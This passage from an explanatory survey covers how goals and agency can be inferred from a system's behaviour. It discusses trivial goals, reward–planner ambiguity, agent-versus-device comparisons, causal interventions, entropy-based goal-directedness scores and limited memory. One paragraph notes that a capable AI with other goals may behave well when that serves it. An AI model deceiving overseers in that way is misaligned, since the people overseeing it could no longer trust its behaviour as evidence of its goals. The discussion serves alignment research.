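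Every deterministic system behaves optimally for some goal, so testing for such a goal can't distinguish agents from other deterministic systems. McGregor and colleagues call this, in a sense, a no-go theorem. They suspect that it will rarely be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does, but nothing in their definition makes one goal a better explanation than another.

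Utility functions over complete trajectories are just as permissive. An observer can assign 1 to every trajectory in which the system acts as it does and 0 to all others, so practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. This is a common complaint about utility functions, but it is a problem for observers rather than designers. A utility function that a designer writes down before building a system constrains the design, since most systems won't maximise it.

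The complaint is also weaker if the observer has seen only part of the behaviour. After a chess program has made forty moves, an observer who ascribes to it the goal of winning can predict something about its next move, while one who ascribes the goal of making exactly those forty moves can't.

### Why simplicity is not enough

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest goal that fits. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann explained in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) why this fails if the observer must also infer how rational the system is. They split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule for turning rewards into actions and may make mistakes. At least three such pairs fit any deterministic policy:

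- a planner that maximises reward, with a reward for exactly the actions that the system takes;
- a planner that minimises reward, with a penalty for exactly those actions;
- a planner that ignores reward and always produces those actions, with a reward of 0 for everything.

If the shortest program for the policy is 10,000 bits long, each of these pairs is only a small, fixed number of bits longer. No other pair can be much shorter, because a planner and a reward function together form a program for the policy. The explanation a person would give may be longer. For example, saying that a chess player wants to win but overlooks attacks by knights also identifies some moves as mistakes, which a program that only reproduces the player's moves doesn't need to do.

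The argument doesn't depend on hidden states, discounting or any other feature of POMDPs. To learn more, an observer has to assume something about how the system chooses its actions, or find evidence beyond its behaviour in one environment.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. In the first, the system is a device, which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. In the second, it is an agent, which does what is best for some goal, apart from occasional errors. The observer starts with equal odds, calculates how probable each kind of explanation makes the behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule.

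A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain the shape of its path. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent. It chooses moves without looking ahead, but its goal of winning is much shorter to describe than its rule, which is a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since both descriptions are about equally short.

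In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, an object moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Its path can be explained as that of an agent, which heads for one of the balloons, or that of a device, which chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ possible rules for a device. They report that the agent explanation is better for some paths and the device explanation for others. An object that changes its target can still count as an agent if it does so rarely.

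Their formulas can also give a misleading answer. Suppose the object moves ten steps in a straight line through empty squares towards the red balloon. Leaving the other balloons aside, this path has a probability of 1/44, or 0.023, if the object is an agent, and 0.0035 if it is a device. The formulas then give a probability of about 0.87 that the object is an agent. After a hundred such steps, the figure would be 0.998. But an object sliding in a straight line would take the same path. The agent explanation does better only because the observer has spread the probability for devices over so many rules. If the rule "keep going straight" had started with half of that probability, the probability of an agent after ten steps would be only 0.04.

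Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative because they accept that the answer depends on the observer. Including every computer program among the devices, and giving shorter programs more weight, would not remove this dependence. One of those programs is a general planner, so any agent can also be described as a device that consists of this planner and a goal. The planner adds a fixed length to the description, however long the observer watches, and this limits the odds in favour of an agent. The limit depends on the programming language. In one where the planner takes only three bits, the odds could never exceed 8 to 1.

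Penalising slow programs weakens this objection, but the penalty doesn't apply to the planning in the agent explanation, so everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of a goal twice. A trivial goal that copies a 100-bit rule then has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the rule itself. This rules out the trivial goal, but the factor of two is the observer's choice.

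Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence also compares lengths. A system scores high if some goal and set of beliefs are much shorter to describe than any policy that achieves the goal as well as the system does. If the rules of chess and the aim of checkmate take 5,000 bits to describe, and the shortest program that plays as well as the system takes a million, the system scores 995,000. A trivial goal scores about zero, because its description already contains the policy. The doorstop also scores about zero, because a policy of doing nothing takes very few bits to describe.

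This measure assumes that the system is good at achieving its goal, so it avoids the three pairs of Armstrong and Mindermann. But it has to count computing time as well as program length, because a short program can play chess perfectly by slowly trying every possible game. If only length counted, the chess program would lose its high score. The length of the shortest program can't be calculated in general, so an observer can only estimate the score.

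Neither proposal requires a POMDP. Orseau and colleagues let the environment and the rewards depend on the whole history, although their experiments use a grid with visible states. Kosoy's measure needs only a utility function and a probability distribution over environments. A POMDP can be a compact way to write these down, which is an advantage if shorter descriptions count for more.

### Changing what the actions do

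Another approach is to intervene on the system instead of only watching it. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the cooling and the room gets colder. The thermostat moves the room toward its set temperature only while the wiring is unchanged.

In *Discovering Agents* (2023), Zachary Kenton and colleagues build a definition on the idea that an agent is a system that adapts when the mechanisms of its environment change. The doorstop and the controller with the copied POMDP both fail this test, because neither would behave differently if its outputs had other effects. A program that plays chess from a fixed table of moves would also fail, however well it played. The result can also depend on when the change happens, since a learning program may adapt to a change during its training but not afterwards.

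*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition doesn't determine what counts as a mechanism. In its example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it. A researcher can draw the causal diagram with or without separate variables for mechanisms, such as the rule by which the mouse responds to the cheese. Both diagrams describe the same situation, but Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent only in the one with mechanism variables.

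The causal test needs several versions of the environment, which an observer can describe as several POMDPs or as one POMDP in which the wiring is a hidden state. It also treats mistakes differently from Biehl and Virgo's definition. Under their definition, a machine with a consistent interpretation as keeping a room warm still has one after the rewiring, but the interpretation now includes a false belief about what the machine's output does. Under the causal test, failing to adapt counts against the machine being an agent.

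Interventions can also narrow down a system's beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that do nearly as well as possible under many changes to their environment. An observer who knows such an agent's utility function can infer from its choices an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility.

In a simple case, a doctor chooses between two treatments. The first works only if a hidden condition is present, and the second only if it is absent. We tell the doctor that the condition is present with probability α and gradually raise α. If the doctor switches from the second treatment to the first at α = 0.4, then 0.4 times the ascribed success rate of the first must equal 0.6 times that of the second. The doctor therefore considers the first treatment 1.5 times as effective in patients with the condition as the second is in patients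 without it.

This calculation assumes that the doctor cares only about curing the patient. A doctor who thought both treatments were equally effective, but disliked the second because of its side effects, could switch at the same point. The observer can infer the doctor's belief from the intervention only because the observer already knows the doctor's goal.

A later theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel concerns agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of sub-goals. Levine reports that one can work out from such an agent's policy how its environment responds to actions. With n sub-goals, the error in each transition probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This explains why the doorstop can have a trivial model, since it has to achieve only one goal in one environment and nobody can instruct it to close the door.

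### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score of their own, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success that is possible, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. They then pick the level whose policy best predicts what the system does. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

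max over β of E[ log π_β(a) ] − log(1/n),

where π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), and E is the average over what the system actually does.

A policy that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time best predicts a mouse that does the same. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a mouse could instead get a negative score.

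The doorstop scores 0 for every goal, because it has only one action and random guessing already predicts that action perfectly. The controller with the copied POMDP scores 0 for any goal about the hidden states, since its actions don't affect them. But if the goal may be about the actions themselves, the controller gets the highest possible score, as does every deterministic policy. Leaving the system's own actions out of the goal therefore avoids trivial goals.

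An observer who uses POMDPs could follow the same rule by letting the reward depend only on states. This would exclude the trivial goals, but also the penalty for listening in the tiger problem. The observer could restore the penalty by including the effort spent in the state, but a record of any other action could be included too. The goals the observer can find therefore depend on which variables the state includes.

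The experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row, where wind sometimes pushed the agent towards the cliff. Policies acted at random part of the time in the first experiment, and were optimal for goal regions of different sizes in the second. MacDermott and colleagues scored each policy against the true reward, and also trained a neural network to search for the reward function over states that gave the highest score.

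| Policy | Score for the true reward | Highest score found |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Acts at random 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Acts at random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Acts at random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Optimal for a goal of one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal for a goal of two squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal for a goal of three squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
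| Optimal for a goal of four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More random policies have lower scores, as expected. Larger goal regions mostly lower the score for the true reward, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The highest score found for any reward stays about the same, because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for only those squares predicts this better than the true reward does.

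Two of the results are less encouraging. With a goal of one square, the best score the search found was lower than the true reward's score, so the search doesn't always find the best reward. For the policy that acts at random 10% of the time, another reward predicts the behaviour far better than the one for which the policy is nearly optimal. This is probably because the predicted policies make serious mistakes less often than harmless ones, whereas the actual policy makes both equally often. An observer who chose the goal with the highest score would therefore choose the wrong one.

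The score also depends on the actual environment, so a system with a goal can score low because its beliefs are false. If a mouse relies on its sense of smell and the smell becomes random, it will go towards the cheese half the time and score 0, even if it still wants the cheese. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment.

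The definition applies to many kinds of causal diagrams, including POMDPs, and to utility functions that aren't discounted sums, but the algorithms require the agent to see the state. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model for goals about its own text would reveal little, because the text is the model's action. They hope instead to measure goals about a neural network's internal states.

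*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason not to infer a system's goals from its success alone. As AI systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals, because a system with other goals may behave well when that serves them. To distinguish such a system from one that aims to be helpful, an observer needs evidence from other situations or from inside the system.

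### Limits on memory

McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power, is the way to tell useful interpretations from trivial ones. Comparing a system only with others that have the same limits can explain behaviour that otherwise looks pointless, such as the absent-minded driver's coin tosses.

But such limits don't exclude any of the trivial goals. If a deterministic policy is the only optimal one among all policies, it is also the only optimal one in any smaller class that contains it. The goal of acting exactly as the system does therefore still fits equally well. To exclude it, the observer also has to limit the goals, for example by their length.

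Limits on memory are more useful when the observer already knows the goal. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who forget as agents that solve a POMDP with a faulty memory. The agent acts on what it remembers, even when that memory is wrong. In the paper's test, an agent has to look at an object in one room of a maze and then go to the end of the maze that has the same object. At each step, it forgets each of its observations of the object with probability θ.

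With perfect memory, the agent looks once and goes straight to the right place. With θ at 0.4, it looks for longer before it leaves, and with θ at 0.7, it goes back to check. If it forgets everything at once, it doesn't look and picks an end at random. An observer who assumed perfect memory would have to explain the return trips by a different goal, such as wanting to be in the room.

Zhu and colleagues then estimated θ from the agent's behaviour. After 100 steps, the average error was less than 0.01, although values such as 0.4 and 0.6 were hard to distinguish at first. The conditions were favourable because the simulated agents followed the same model that the observer used to interpret them. The observer also knew the maze, the reward and how the agents forgot.

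This approach keeps the hidden states and rewards of a POMDP but gives up the usual belief update. When a memory changes, the agent has to recompute its belief from everything it now remembers, because its last belief and latest observation are no longer enough. The approach also leaves the agent's goals ambiguous. An agent that goes straight to a random end of the maze may have no memory, or it may have a perfect memory and be equally happy with either end.
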